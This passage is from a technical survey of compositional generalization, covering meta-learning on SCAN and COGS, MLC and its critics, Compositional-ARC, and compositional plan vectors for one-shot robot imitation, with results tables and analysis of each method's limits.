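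During meta-training, the network's weights change after every episode based on its errors on the queries. After meta-training, the weights stay fixed, and the network only has to store a new example in its memory to learn a new meaning for "jump".

### Why the words change meaning

SCAN's four verbs can be matched to its four verb actions in 24 ways. Lake used 23 of these pairings for meta-training and kept for the test the ordinary one, in which "jump" means JUMP and so on. Each episode used one pairing and contained 20 support commands and 20 queries from the full SCAN dataset. In one episode "jump" might mean WALK and "run" might mean JUMP.

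This makes it useless to store a meaning for "jump" in the weights. Over the 23 pairings, "jump" means JUMP in five and each of the other three actions in six, so any fixed guess is wrong about three quarters of the time. The network can do better only by looking up the verb in the support set. Words like "twice" and "after" always mean the same thing, so the weights can store their meanings. Training therefore favors learning "x twice" as a pattern with a gap that the network fills from memory, so that "jump" acts as a variable. Lake describes the result as treating "jump around right twice and walk thrice" as the template "x around right twice and y thrice".

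Lake first tried the idea on a simpler problem from developmental psychology. Children who see a cup and an unfamiliar object, such as a cherry pitter, and hear "Show me the dax" tend to pick the unfamiliar object, apparently because they assume the cup already has a name. Ordinary neural networks tend to match new words to familiar things instead. In Lake's version, each episode has four invented words and four colours, and the support set gives the meaning of only three of the words. The network has to infer that the fourth word means the remaining colour and then translate sequences of two to six words. It trained on 19 of the 24 possible ways to match the words to the colours and scored 100% on the other five.

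### Results on SCAN

The standard model in Lake's comparison is the same network without the memory, trained in the usual way with fixed meanings.

| Test | Standard model | Meta sequence-to-sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Add jump | 0.03% | 99.95% |
| Add jump, with 20 extra primitives | 12.26% | 98.71% |
| Around right | 0.0% | 99.96% |
| Length | 7.71% | 16.64% |

In the "add jump" test, the support set contained only the four bare verbs with their ordinary meanings. The network had never trained with so little in its memory, but it still gave the exact action sequence for almost every command that combines "jump" with other words. But the comparison in the first row favors Lake's method. Its meta-training included commands such as "jump twice", and in five of the 23 pairings the correct output for that command was JUMP JUMP, whereas the standard model saw "jump" only on its own.

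The second row shows a stricter test. Lake added 20 made-up verbs and 20 made-up actions, drew four of each for every episode, and never paired "jump" with JUMP during meta-training. The possible pairings far outnumber the training episodes, so the network cannot have memorised them all. The standard model, trained on the same 24 verbs with fixed meanings and again shown "jump" only on its own, improved to just 12%. The meta-trained network had still seen "jump" used with other meanings inside longer commands, which probably explains part of its advantage.

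The "around right" test used the same approach with directions. Lake added two directions, forward and backward, and shuffled the meanings of all four during training, never giving "right" its usual meaning. At test time the network received only "turn left" and "turn right" with their ordinary actions as examples, and it carried out "around right" almost perfectly.

Lake also removed parts of the system to find out which ones matter. During meta-training, the network normally has to reproduce the answers in the support set as well as answer the queries, an extra objective Lake calls the support loss. Although the support answers are already in memory, removing this loss lowered accuracy on "add jump" to 5.43%. These runs usually learned the fixed words, such as "twice" and "after", but did not learn to look up the verbs. With the 20 extra primitives, removing the support loss made no real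 difference (accuracy was 99.48%), presumably because the network can hardly reduce its errors without using its memory. Decoder attention mattered in both versions. When the decoder received only the last row of C, accuracy was 10.32% with four verbs and 9.29% with 24.

Length remained a problem even though Lake designed the meta-training to address it. The support commands needed fewer than 12 actions and the queries 12 to 22, so the network practised going from shorter examples to longer answers. At test time it had 100 support examples of up to 22 actions and had to write sequences of 24 to 28. It got about one in six right. Practice at one jump in length did not transfer well to the next. (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues later put these SCAN scores beside those of fine-tuned language models.)

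### What the designer has to supply

The researcher has to design the family of related problems, which requires knowledge about the test. For "add jump", Lake had to know that the verbs are interchangeable and that "twice" and "after" are not. For "around right", he had to know that the directions are interchangeable. The network learns how to use this structure, but the researcher has already indicated which words are variables by shuffling their meanings.

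Every word and action also has to appear somewhere in meta-training. The network can give a familiar word a new meaning, but it cannot handle a word it has no vector for or produce an action outside its vocabulary. Lake calls this a limited notion of a variable. It falls short of what the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had demanded of neural networks, which was to generalize beyond the space covered by training.

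Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, tried to reduce the design work by making the small problems out of an ordinary training set. Their method draws a random batch of examples, then a second batch of similar ones, which tend to share words with the first but arrange them differently. For example, "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table" might bring in "The block was changed by the girl". The method takes a trial step on the first batch, θ′ = θ − α∇L₁(θ), where θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, and L₁ and L₂ for the losses on the two batches. The actual update reduces L₁(θ) + L₂(θ′), which favours steps on the first batch that also help on the second. This discourages memorising long phrases, which rarely helps on both.

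Conklin and colleagues found that this method improved accuracy on COGS and on SCAN's MCD splits compared with ordinary training of the same networks. The method requires no advance knowledge of the test. But it does not teach the model to pick up a new meaning from a few examples at test time, which was the most striking ability of Lake's network.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

Four years later, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) replaced the special memory with a standard transformer, trained by a method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The transformer receives the worked examples and the query as one long input, and its ordinary attention layers do the lookup. The network has only about 1.4 million weights.

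The episodes are more varied than in 2019. Each of the 100,000 training episodes has its own randomly generated grammar, with four words that each stand for a colour and three function words that rearrange or repeat colours. The grammar that Lake and Baroni kept for the main test shows how this works. Suppose "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Then the function words behave as follows:

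- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED.
- "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "kiki" swaps everything before it with everything after it, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

Combining the last two gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN for "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The network gets 14 examples like these and has to answer 10 new queries. Some of the queries use a colour word that appears only on its own in the examples, as "jump" did in SCAN. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 examples got every query wrong in all ten runs.

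#### Comparison with people

Twenty-five people did the same task online. They gave the exact answer in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% of cases where the answer was longer than any they had studied. About a quarter of their errors came from translating every word as a single colour, as if "fep" were a colour too. Another common mistake was keeping the colours in word order when "kiki" should have reversed them.

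The best run of the MLC network got 100% when it gave its most probable answer to each query. Lake and Baroni report in the paper's supplement that a typical run averaged 92.9%. When the best run instead sampled answers from its own probabilities, it scored 82.4%, close to the human figure, and made the same two kinds of mistakes as people.

This resemblance is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make these mistakes. In a fifth of the training queries, they replaced the right answer with the kind of wrong answer people give, a proportion chosen to match human accuracy. A hand-written symbolic model with the same biases built in predicted people's answers about as well as the network did (log-likelihoods of −357 and −358, where closer to zero is better). In a more informative experiment, Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of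 seven invented phrases without any examples. After training on some of these people's guesses, the network predicted the guesses of the rest much better than the symbolic model did (−693 against −1,009). So the network can learn human habits that nobody wrote down as rules, at least within this task.

Lake and Baroni also tested the network on 26 function rules that had not appeared in any training episode, and its three main versions applied them with over 99% accuracy. Because the rules were new, the network must have done more than choose from a stored list, although the rules had the same general form as the training rules and the queries applied them to single colour words.

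#### Comparison with GPT-4

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest available model. Its best score was 58%, when it received all ten queries at once and the examples and queries were sorted from shortest answer to longest, which reveals something about each answer's length. It scored 39% when it received the queries one at a time and 14% when the examples and queries were in random order. Adding five complete training episodes to the prompt did not help.

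The results show that GPT-4 in 2023 was fragile on this task and that a small network with the right practice did far better, but they reveal little about general models as a class. The MLC network had practised on 100,000 problems of this kind, whereas GPT-4 had at most five. GPT-4 also had little room to work out its answers in writing, because it was limited to 32 tokens (word fragments) for a single query and 256 for a batch of ten.

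#### SCAN and COGS

For the established benchmarks, Lake and Baroni went back to shuffling word meanings and drew all examples from each benchmark's training set. The table gives accuracy for MLC and for the same transformer with ordinary training. "Opposite right" is a SCAN split like "around right".

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| SCAN, add jump | 0.73% | 99.78% |
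| SCAN, around right | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, opposite right | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| COGS, ordinary test sentences | 99.88% | 99.66% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.92% | 99.13% |
| SCAN, length | – | 0% |
| COGS, 3 structural cases | – | 0% |

MLC gets almost everything right on tests that put familiar or newly introduced words into familiar structures, but it gets nothing right on tests that require longer outputs or new sentence structures.

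The margin on COGS is also smaller than on SCAN. An ordinary transformer trained for long enough already gets 94% of the lexical cases right. To gain the last few points, the designers had to specify which groups of words to shuffle, including 406 common nouns and 103 names. They also added a rule that occasionally turns a common noun into a name and removes its article. These additions are much less than a grammar of English, but they are specific to the benchmark.

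According to Lake and Baroni, the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries differ from its examples, but it does not extend to new kinds of episode. They suggest giving large language models this kind of practice too, by alternating it with ordinary training on text.

### The same training on spatial puzzles

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the method works outside language. Its puzzles show coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid before and after a change. The five basic changes are moving, rotating, reflecting, extending and recolouring an object. What happens to an object depends on its shape, its colour and whether a particular second object is nearby. For example, if L-shaped objects move down one cell and green objects flip, a green L does both.

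Each puzzle gives twelve examples, six showing a single change and six showing two changes together. The model must then apply all three changes to one object, which the examples do not show. The combinations of three changes in the test puzzles were also absent from training.

A transformer with 5.7 million weights, trained with MLC, solved 78.26% of the test puzzles. GPT-4o solved 0.99%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.66% and o3-mini, at its low-effort setting, 0.53%. OpenAI and Google released these three models in 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what models from late 2026 can do.

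Mondorf and colleagues also ran an easier version in which the examples showed all three changes combined. On this version, o3-mini scored 64%, so it could often copy a combination it had seen. It very rarely built one from its parts, and in over 30% of its errors it applied only a single change.

The closest competitor was an eight-billion-weight language model that won the 2024 ARC Prize, a competition on similar puzzles. It scored 0.70% without further training and 78.20% after fine-tuning on the examples in the test puzzles. So a network more than a thousand times smaller did as well as a large model trained for this kind of puzzle. The general models had no such training, whereas the small network was trained on nearly 83,000 puzzles from the same generator. The result is good evidence that practice at combining parts works for images as well as words, but weak evidence that the small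 network has a more general ability than the large ones.

Mondorf and colleagues trained the network on three more splits of the data, and its accuracy averaged 87% over all four. The average dropped to 21% when the examples with two changes were left out, but only to 75% when the examples with one change were left out. The network apparently generalizes to three changes much more easily from two changes than from one.

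### Does the network learn rules?

Lake and Baroni presented MLC as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge. Several critics have since tested the released network in more detail and concluded that it does something narrower than learning rules.

One problem is that the test contained little that was new. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the grammars in the 200 validation episodes with the 100,000 in training. If we ignore which word stands for which colour or function, 179 of the 200 validation episodes had a combination of function rules that had already occurred in training. In the worst validation episodes, the network answered only 41% to 54% of the queries correctly. In one of these, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice", although the examples clearly distinguished them.

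Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network further on the grammar that people had learned. They kept the 14 examples and replaced the queries with 100 new strings from the same grammar, trying every assignment of words to colours. They used the version of the network trained only on correct answers, so it cannot have learned its errors from human ones. It got 51 of the strings right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment.

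Small changes to a string could greatly reduce the network's accuracy. Let "zup" be the colour word that the examples show only on its own. The network could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but when "dax" replaced the first "zup", it was right for only 46% of the assignments. Accuracy on this second string also depended on the colour that "zup" stood for, and was 62% for green but 16% for yellow. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples, which raised the 46% to 64%. However, a system that had learned the rules should be equally accurate whatever the order or the colour.

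Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed "fep" so that it repeated a colour some other number of times. Training had included rules with outputs of two to eight colours. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, less accurately as the number rose, but it could not learn to output it once or nine times. They also trained a new network without rules of length four, and it did not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training had included lengths three and five.

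In the most thorough test, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (November 2026), Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues retrained Lake and Baroni's transformer and a version of Lake's 2019 network on the same episodes, and also tested the three released transformers. Their work helps separate the failures that Lake and Baroni predicted from those they did not.

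The predicted failures occur on problems outside the range of training. Inputs and outputs in training never exceeded eight symbols, and the retrained transformer almost always stopped after eight, even when the right answer was longer. It also did badly on rules with a new form, such as a function word that takes three arguments or one that ignores an argument. By contrast, it scored 95% on new pairings of rule parts it had seen separately, almost the same as on pairings it had already seen. The examples showed the new forms just as often as the new pairings, so a lack of evidence in the episode cannot explain the difference.

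Other failures occurred well inside the training range:

- As the length of the query increased from two words to eight, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. The 2019 design fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both networks could still reproduce the support examples almost perfectly.
- Willkomm and colleagues put two familiar rules in one episode, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps them in order. The transformer answered queries that used the reversing rule three times in a row perfectly. When the order-preserving rule replaced the middle one, it got none right.
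- It could still do the parts of these failed queries. When Willkomm and colleagues asked for the inner expression and the outer step separately, with the same examples, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. In the whole query, it usually answered as if all three rules were the reversing one.

The last result seems the most damaging. The rules, lengths and type of episode were all familiar, and the examples included both ways of combining the two rules in pairs, so the limits Lake and Baroni stated do not cover this result. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network succeeds by "recombination, not rule abstraction", meaning that it puts new words into structures it has practised but does not learn a rule it can apply anywhere.

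One possible reply is that people also make mistakes. They got only about four in five queries right in Lake and Baroni's experiment, so a network meant to match human behaviour should not have to be perfect. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that an ability can be systematic even when a person's use of it is not. Someone may stumble over a sentence because they are tired, or because it names a person they have bad memories of, and still have the ability to understand it. The 1988 challenge was about the ability. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that Lake and Baroni tested people on only a handful of complex strings, so the human data do not cover the strings on which the network failed.

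Woydt and colleagues make a related distinction between consistent and inconsistent errors. A learner that misreads an ambiguous phrase the same way every time is following a rule, though the wrong one. The network sometimes grouped the words differently in queries with the same structure, which is harder to explain as a human-like misunderstanding.

The critics' answer is fairly convincing on the 1988 challenge itself, which was never about matching human scores. It is incomplete as an answer about human-like behaviour, because nobody has given people the new tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that human performance on their rule-form and composition tests is unknown. It would be surprising if people solved both parts of a query almost every time and the whole query almost never, but this is a guess until someone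 runs the experiment.

The failures also occurred in small networks trained on short sequences. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that large language models may have a similar weakness hidden by the scale of their training data, but they did not test any. To find out whether more practice would solve the problem in the small networks, they propose widening the range of training episodes and checking whether the failure on combined rules disappears or only moves to longer combinations.

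## Compositional plan vectors: adding and subtracting tasks

Lake's network learns a new word from a few examples in its support set. A robot can similarly learn a new task from one demonstration, but it then has to act for dozens of steps and keep track of what it has already done. *Plan Arithmetic* (Devin, Geng and colleagues, 2019) proposed handling this with a compositional plan vector (CPV), which encodes what a stretch of behaviour accomplishes. The vector for a whole task should equal the sum of the vectors for its parts, so subtracting the vectors for the finished parts should leave the vector for the remaining ones. The idea came from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

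### Learning from one demonstration

In one-shot imitation learning, an agent receives a single demonstration of a task and must do the same task from a different starting point without further training. Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, meta-trained a network for this on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. The network receives the whole first demonstration and one moment from the second, and learns to output the action the demonstrator took at that moment. Because the two demonstrations start from different positions, copying the movements of the first does not work.

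Duan and colleagues tested the idea on stacking blocks into towers, with 140 arrangements for training and 43 others for testing. Their network stored the demonstration and used attention to find the part that matched the current situation. On short tasks, a network that received only the final arrangement did as well. On longer tasks the full demonstration worked better, even though the final arrangement fully specifies the task. They suggest that the demonstration also shows which block to stack first.

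*Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (James, Bloesch and Davison, 2018) compressed the demonstration into one short vector. The encoder uses only the first and last images and scales its output to length 1, and the control network receives the same vector at every step. An extra loss pulls together the vectors of demonstrations of the same task and pushes apart those of different tasks. When a simulated arm had to reach for a target of a given colour, the system succeeded 86% of the time with the extra loss and 10% without it. Devin and colleagues used the system, under the name TecNet, as their main baseline.

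Vectors of length 1 are poorly suited to addition. The sum of two of them usually has a different length, so the policy (the network that chooses actions) would receive an input unlike any in training. The vector for felling three trees also cannot be three times the vector for felling one, because both must have length 1.

### The policy

The CPV encoder, g, also uses only the first and last states of a stretch of behaviour, but the length of its output can vary. Suppose the reference demonstration ran from state o₀ʳᵉᶠ to state o_Tʳᵉᶠ, and the agent's own attempt started in o₀ and has now reached oₜ. The agent chooses its next action as follows:

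1. The encoder computes v = g(o₀ʳᵉᶠ, o_Tʳᵉᶠ), which represents everything the demonstration accomplished.
2. The encoder computes u = g(o₀, oₜ), which represents what the agent has accomplished so far.
3. The policy π receives the current observation and the difference v − u, and outputs a probability for each action.

As one equation, the policy is

π(aₜ | oₜ, g(o₀ʳᵉᶠ, o_Tʳᵉᶠ) − g(o₀, oₜ)).

The policy has no other information about the task, so it can succeed only if the difference describes the remaining work. Devin and colleagues rely on this constraint to give the vectors their structure. They provide no list of skills and no labels marking where each subtask ends.

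### Red cube out, yellow cube in

Suppose a demonstration shows a red cube coming out of a box and a yellow cube going in. The vectors in the experiments have 64 or 512 numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. Let "red out" be (2, 1) and "yellow in" be (1, 3), so the whole task is their sum, (3, 4).

| Moment | Done so far (u) | Left to do (v − u) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (3, 4) |
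| Red cube is out | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Yellow cube is in | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |

In the second row, the difference is the vector for "yellow in". If the policy has practised that subtask in other demonstrations, it can reuse what it learned there. In the first row, the difference contains both subtasks but not their order. The policy has to learn that a full box must be emptied first, and the current observation shows that the box is full.

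Plan vectors can also represent how many times a task must be done. Let "chop down a tree" be (1, 2) and "make a loaf of bread" be (3, 1). Chopping down two trees and making one loaf is then (5, 5). After the agent chops down the first tree, the remaining vector is (4, 3), the sum for one tree and one loaf. A list of the skills still needed, without counts, would be the same before and after the first tree.

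A user can request the tasks from two demonstrations by adding the demonstrations' vectors and giving the policy the sum. Devin and colleagues never trained the policy on such sums, so they used them to test whether the representation is compositional.

If the addition rule held exactly, g(A, C) would equal g(A, B) + g(B, C) for any states A, B and C. Setting A = B = C shows that doing nothing has the zero vector. Setting C = A shows that the vector for undoing a task is the negative of the vector for doing it. In effect, the encoder would give every state a position, and a task would be the displacement between two positions. A trained encoder follows the rule only approximately.

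### Three losses

Each training example is a pair of demonstrations of the same task, i. One includes the actions, and the other is a reference for which only the first and last states are needed. The imitation loss is the usual one for copying an expert:

L_IL = Σᵢ Σₜ −log π(aₜⁱ | oₜⁱ, g(o₀ʳᵉᶠⁱ, o_Tʳᵉᶠⁱ) − g(o₀ⁱ, oₜⁱ)).

The imitation loss is small when the policy gives a high probability to the expert's action at every step. It trains the encoder as well as the policy, because the policy's errors depend on the vectors the encoder produces.

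The other two losses compare three vectors with ℓ(a, p, n) = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0). The loss is zero when a is at least 1 closer to p than to n. If a is 0.5 away from p and 1.2 away from n, the loss is 0.3.

The homomorphism loss cuts a demonstration in two at each time t and compares the sum of the halves with the whole:

L_Hom = Σᵢ Σₜ ℓ(g(o₀ⁱ, oₜⁱ) + g(oₜⁱ, o_Tⁱ), g(o₀ⁱ, o_Tⁱ), g(o₀ʲ, o_Tʲ)).

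A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure. Here, joining two stretches of behaviour should correspond to adding their vectors. The third vector comes from a different demonstration, j. Without it, the encoder could satisfy this rule by outputting zero for everything.

The pair loss makes the demonstration's vector similar to the vector of its own reference and different from that of another reference:

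L_Pair = Σᵢ Σₜ ℓ(g(o₀ⁱ, o_Tⁱ), g(o₀ʳᵉᶠⁱ, o_Tʳᵉᶠⁱ), g(o₀ʳᵉᶠʲ, o_Tʳᵉᶠʲ)).

The two demonstrations start from different layouts, so this loss encourages the encoder to represent what happened and ignore what the scene looked like. Devin and colleagues adapted the loss from James and colleagues. Like all training on such pairs, it requires someone to know that both demonstrations show the same task. The method therefore still needs some labelling, though less than its competitors.

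### The crafting world

The first test environment is a small grid seen from above, with trees, rocks, logs, wheat, bread, hammers and axes. The agent can move in four directions, pick things up and drop them. The five skills are chopping a tree into logs, building a house from logs, breaking a rock, making bread, and eating bread. A task is a list of skills, possibly with repeats. Lists of one to four skills give 125 different tasks if order is ignored and 780 if order counts.

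Devin and colleagues trained every model on 40,000 pairs of demonstrations with up to four skills. A planning program produced the demonstrations, with 10% noise in its actions. To succeed, the agent had to perform the same skills on the same types of object as in the reference demonstration. It was allowed about three times as many steps as the planner needed on average.

The simplest baseline feeds the first and last images of the reference and the first and current images of the attempt into one network. The "task embedding" rows are TecNet without the scaling to length 1. Their policy receives the same reference vector throughout, so these rows show the effect of the extra losses without subtraction. The table gives the mean percentage success rate and standard deviation over three training runs. In the last three columns, the policy received the sum of the vectors of two demonstrations,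 each with the number of skills shown. The simplest baseline received the average of the demonstrations' images instead.

| Model | 4 skills | 8 skills | 16 skills | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 4 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four images, one network | 29 ± 2 | 9 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 29 ± 10 | 24 ± 5 | 5 ± 2 |
| TecNet | 49 ± 11 | 17 ± 7 | 7 ± 6 | 59 ± 11 | 43 ± 11 | 29 ± 23 |
| Task embedding, imitation loss only | 53 ± 4 | 28 ± 2 | 25 ± 20 | 32 ± 1 | 44 ± 25 | 18 ± 12 |
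| Task embedding, pair loss | 64 ± 1 | 31 ± 1 | 18 ± 2 | 55 ± 3 | 53 ± 8 | 21 ± 2 |
| Task embedding, both extra losses | 61 ± 8 | 28 ± 8 | 13 ± 2 | 60 ± 1 | 47 ± 7 | 23 ± 7 |
| CPV, imitation loss only | 51 ± 8 | 19 ± 5 | 9 ± 2 | 31 ± 16 | 30 ± 15 | 5 ± 2 |
| CPV, pair loss | 68 ± 11 | 44 ± 14 | 31 ± 13 | 2 ± 3 | 1 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 |
| CPV, homomorphism loss | 63 ± 3 | 35 ± 5 | 27 ± 8 | 71 ± 8 | 60 ± 11 | 26 ± 14 |
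| CPV, both extra losses | 73 ± 2 | 40 ± 3 | 28 ± 6 | 76 ± 3 | 64 ± 6 | 30 ± 10 |

The full method is clearly best at adding two one-skill tasks, scoring 76% against 60% for the best model without subtraction. It is probably also best on pairs of two-skill tasks. On pairs of four-skill tasks, its 30% is about the same as TecNet's 29%, and both figures varied a lot between runs.

Adding vectors lowered the policy's success rate only modestly. Given the sum of the vectors from two two-skill demonstrations, the policy completed all four skills 64% of the time, compared with 73% when one demonstration showed all four. For eight skills, the rates were 30% and 40%.

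With the pair loss alone, the success rate on sums was 2% or less, although the same model was among the best at following a single long demonstration. The pair loss controls which vectors are close together but not where the sum of two vectors lands, which is probably why the policy could not use the sums. The homomorphism loss constrains where the sums land.

#### Tasks twice as long

Devin and colleagues say that CPVs generalize to tasks with twice as many skills as those in training. The policy completed 40% of eight-skill tasks, so the claim is partly true. The best task embedding reached 31% without any subtraction, nine points lower. On sixteen-skill tasks, the full method's 28% is within the noise of the plain task embedding's 25 ± 20%.

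Some decline is unavoidable, because a longer task has more places to go wrong. If the risk of failure per skill stayed constant, a 73% success rate on four skills would become 53% on eight and 28% on sixteen. The actual success rate is lower than this on eight skills and matches it on sixteen. With only three training runs per model, the difference on eight may not be meaningful, and accumulated failures on individual skills could explain much of the drop.

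The other columns almost certainly test familiar tasks, since there are only 120 combinations of two to four skills and training used 40,000 pairs. The four-skill column measures performance on these tasks on new maps. The smaller sums also involve familiar tasks, though the policy had never received a vector made by addition. In SCAN, "jump" appears in training only by itself, but no skill does here, so the experiment tests longer tasks and vector addition but not new combinations in the sense of SCAN or CFQ.

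### Picking and placing

The second environment has a simulated robot arm, four coloured cubes and a box with a lid. The skills are placing a cube in a corner, stacking it on another cube and putting it in the box, which may require removing the lid and putting it back. The models receive the numerical positions of all the objects and predict where to grasp and where to let go. Devin and colleagues trained them on 180,000 demonstrations with one or two skills. They again did three training runs and reported results from the best point in each.

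| Model | 1 skill | 2 skills | 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations, one network | 65 ± 7 | 34 ± 8 | 6 ± 2 |
| TecNet | 82 ± 6 | 50 ± 2 | 33 ± 4 |
| Task embedding, imitation loss only | 91 ± 2 | 55 ± 5 | 22 ± 2 |
| CPV, imitation loss only | 87 ± 2 | 55 ± 2 | 52 ± 2 |
| CPV, both extra losses | 87 ± 4 | 54 ± 4 | 56 ± 6 |

Here CPVs scored 56% on sums, compared with 33% for TecNet and 22% for the plain task embedding, and the gap is well outside the noise. The CPV policy did as well with the sum of two one-skill vectors as with a single demonstration of both skills. Given one ordinary demonstration, it was no better than the task embedding.

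Devin and colleagues conclude that composing tasks requires both the subtraction and the extra losses. The pick-and-place results support the need for subtraction but not for the extra losses, since subtraction without any extra loss reached 52%. In the crafting world, the same model reached only 31% on pairs of one-skill tasks. This is plausibly because differences between object positions are already meaningful numbers, whereas the crafting encoder has to extract them from images.

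A smaller third experiment uses first-person views in ViZDoom, a research environment based on a video game. Each skill is reaching one of four waypoints, and the training routes included up to three waypoints. Adding two one-waypoint vectors worked 91% of the time, compared with 48% for TecNet. Adding two two-waypoint vectors worked 64% of the time, compared with 0% for TecNet. Devin and colleagues give no error bars.

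### Reviewers and a rerun

One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, found the experiments "slightly thin" and asked for a comparison with the attention-based network of Duan and colleagues. The published paper does not include one. Another reviewer asked why Devin and colleagues had built new environments when existing ones would have made comparison easier. A third asked why they had not described the tasks in language. After the first reviewer raised their score, the area chair reported that all the reviewers considered the experiments sufficient.

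Bian, Mendez and Hadfield (2022), an outside group, reran the method in the same crafting world for *Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals*. They used sequences of two to eight tasks and tested on tasks absent from training. CPVs succeeded 39% of the time on average, which is a little disappointing next to the original results because training now included sequences of up to eight tasks.

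Bian and colleagues argue that a long remaining plan distracts the policy, since most of it is irrelevant to the next few steps. Their method, CASE, computes a short-term goal by a second subtraction:

W = g(current state, goal state) − g(reference waypoint, reference end).

The waypoint is the state of the reference demonstration four steps beyond the agent's progress. Suppose the agent has two trees and a loaf left, written as (5, 5), and the reference at its waypoint has one tree and a loaf left, written as (4, 3). Then W is (1, 2), which means "chop down a tree".

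CASE averaged 64% in its basic form and 69% with further additions, and Bian and colleagues report an improvement of over 30% on the earlier method. Most of that gain comes from an image of the finished state in the agent's own world, which CASE receives and the original CPV policy does not. When Bian and colleagues gave the CPV policy the same image, its average rose to 65%. CASE kept a lead of 3 to 4 points on sequences of two to four tasks, and a larger one on longer sequences, which modestly supports the idea that distant subtasks distract the policy. A robot in a real kitchen would rarely have an image of the finished state.

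### What sums leave out

Addition gives the same result in any order, so a plan vector cannot record the order of subtasks. Devin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the policy to work out what must come first. The policy can do this when the environment enforces the order, as with a full box or a house that needs logs, but not when the order is only the demonstrator's preference. Under a purely additive scheme, SCAN's "jump and walk" and "walk and jump" would have the same vector, although they require different action sequences. The crafting world does not test for this weakness, because success there depends on which skills the agent performs, not on their order.

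The task must also change something the agent can observe. The encoder uses only the first and last states, so lifting a block and putting it back looks the same as doing nothing. Devin and colleagues exclude such tasks and assume that the agent can observe the whole environment. Checking that a door is locked would have no plan vector, nor would a task that depends on how a movement is done. The policy equation has a more general form in which g encodes every state in between, but they did not use it in their experiments.

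All three environments are small simulations with a handful of skills, and the demonstrations came from programs or planners with access to the rules. The experiments therefore do not show whether adding plan vectors would still work with hundreds of skills, some of which interfere with each other.

### Buying composition with labels

Other methods of the period obtained reusable skills by training the network with a description of how tasks divide into parts. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) gives each task a short list of named subtasks, called a sketch. Each name has its own small policy, which runs until it outputs a stop signal, and then the next policy takes over. This applies module networks to behaviour over time, with the sketch as the layout. The agent learns what "get wood" involves from rewards for completed tasks,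 because the same policy has to work in every sketch that contains the name.

In a different crafting game, the sketch policies completed 77% of attempts at two held-out four-step tasks without further training. A single network that received the sketch as an input completed 1%. Sketches preserve the order of subtasks, but someone has to write one for each new task. Without a sketch, the agent reached 76% after finding a suitable sequence of subtasks by trial and error.

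*Neural Task Programming* (Xu, Nair and colleagues, 2017) used much richer labels, with a hard-coded expert supplying the correct breakdown of every training demonstration. The network takes a demonstration and repeatedly chooses a subprogram and the segment of the demonstration to pass to it. At the lowest level, it calls ready-made robot commands such as "move to" and "grip".

Xu and colleagues trained a network to sort four kinds of object into four containers, using 4 of the 256 possible assignments. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on unseen assignments, even with 40 objects. The success rate of a version without the hierarchy fell from about 40% to 25% as the number of objects grew. Accuracy also declined on longer tasks when every subprogram could see the whole demonstration. Restricting what each part receives seems to make it easier to reuse, as with the narrow connections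 in Vector-NMN.

These scores are not comparable with those of CPVs because the environments and the amount of built-in knowledge differ. They do suggest that by 2017 models could generalize to much longer tasks if researchers supplied the hierarchy. CPVs don't need a supplied hierarchy, but they are considerably less reliable.

### Demonstrations and pretrained policies

Neither Devin and colleagues nor Bian and colleagues compared CPVs with a pretrained model. Related arithmetic appears in temporal representation alignment, a later method for training robot policies, and in task vectors, which are differences between model weights rather than descriptions of behaviour.

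Research on one-shot imitation continues. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one-shot imitation as one of two historical roots of robot policies that adapt to examples without changing their weights. The closest recent test of new skill combinations is *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026). Its policy receives a whole demonstration, including the actions, and uses attention to find the part that matches its current progress. This is closer to the approach of Duan and colleagues than to a single plan vector.

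In simulation, using the full demonstration instead of an image of the finished drawing reduced errors on unseen drawings by 80.7%. Removing the actions from the demonstration made the drawings worse. Both results suggest that an encoder restricted to first and last states loses useful information, at least when fine movements matter.

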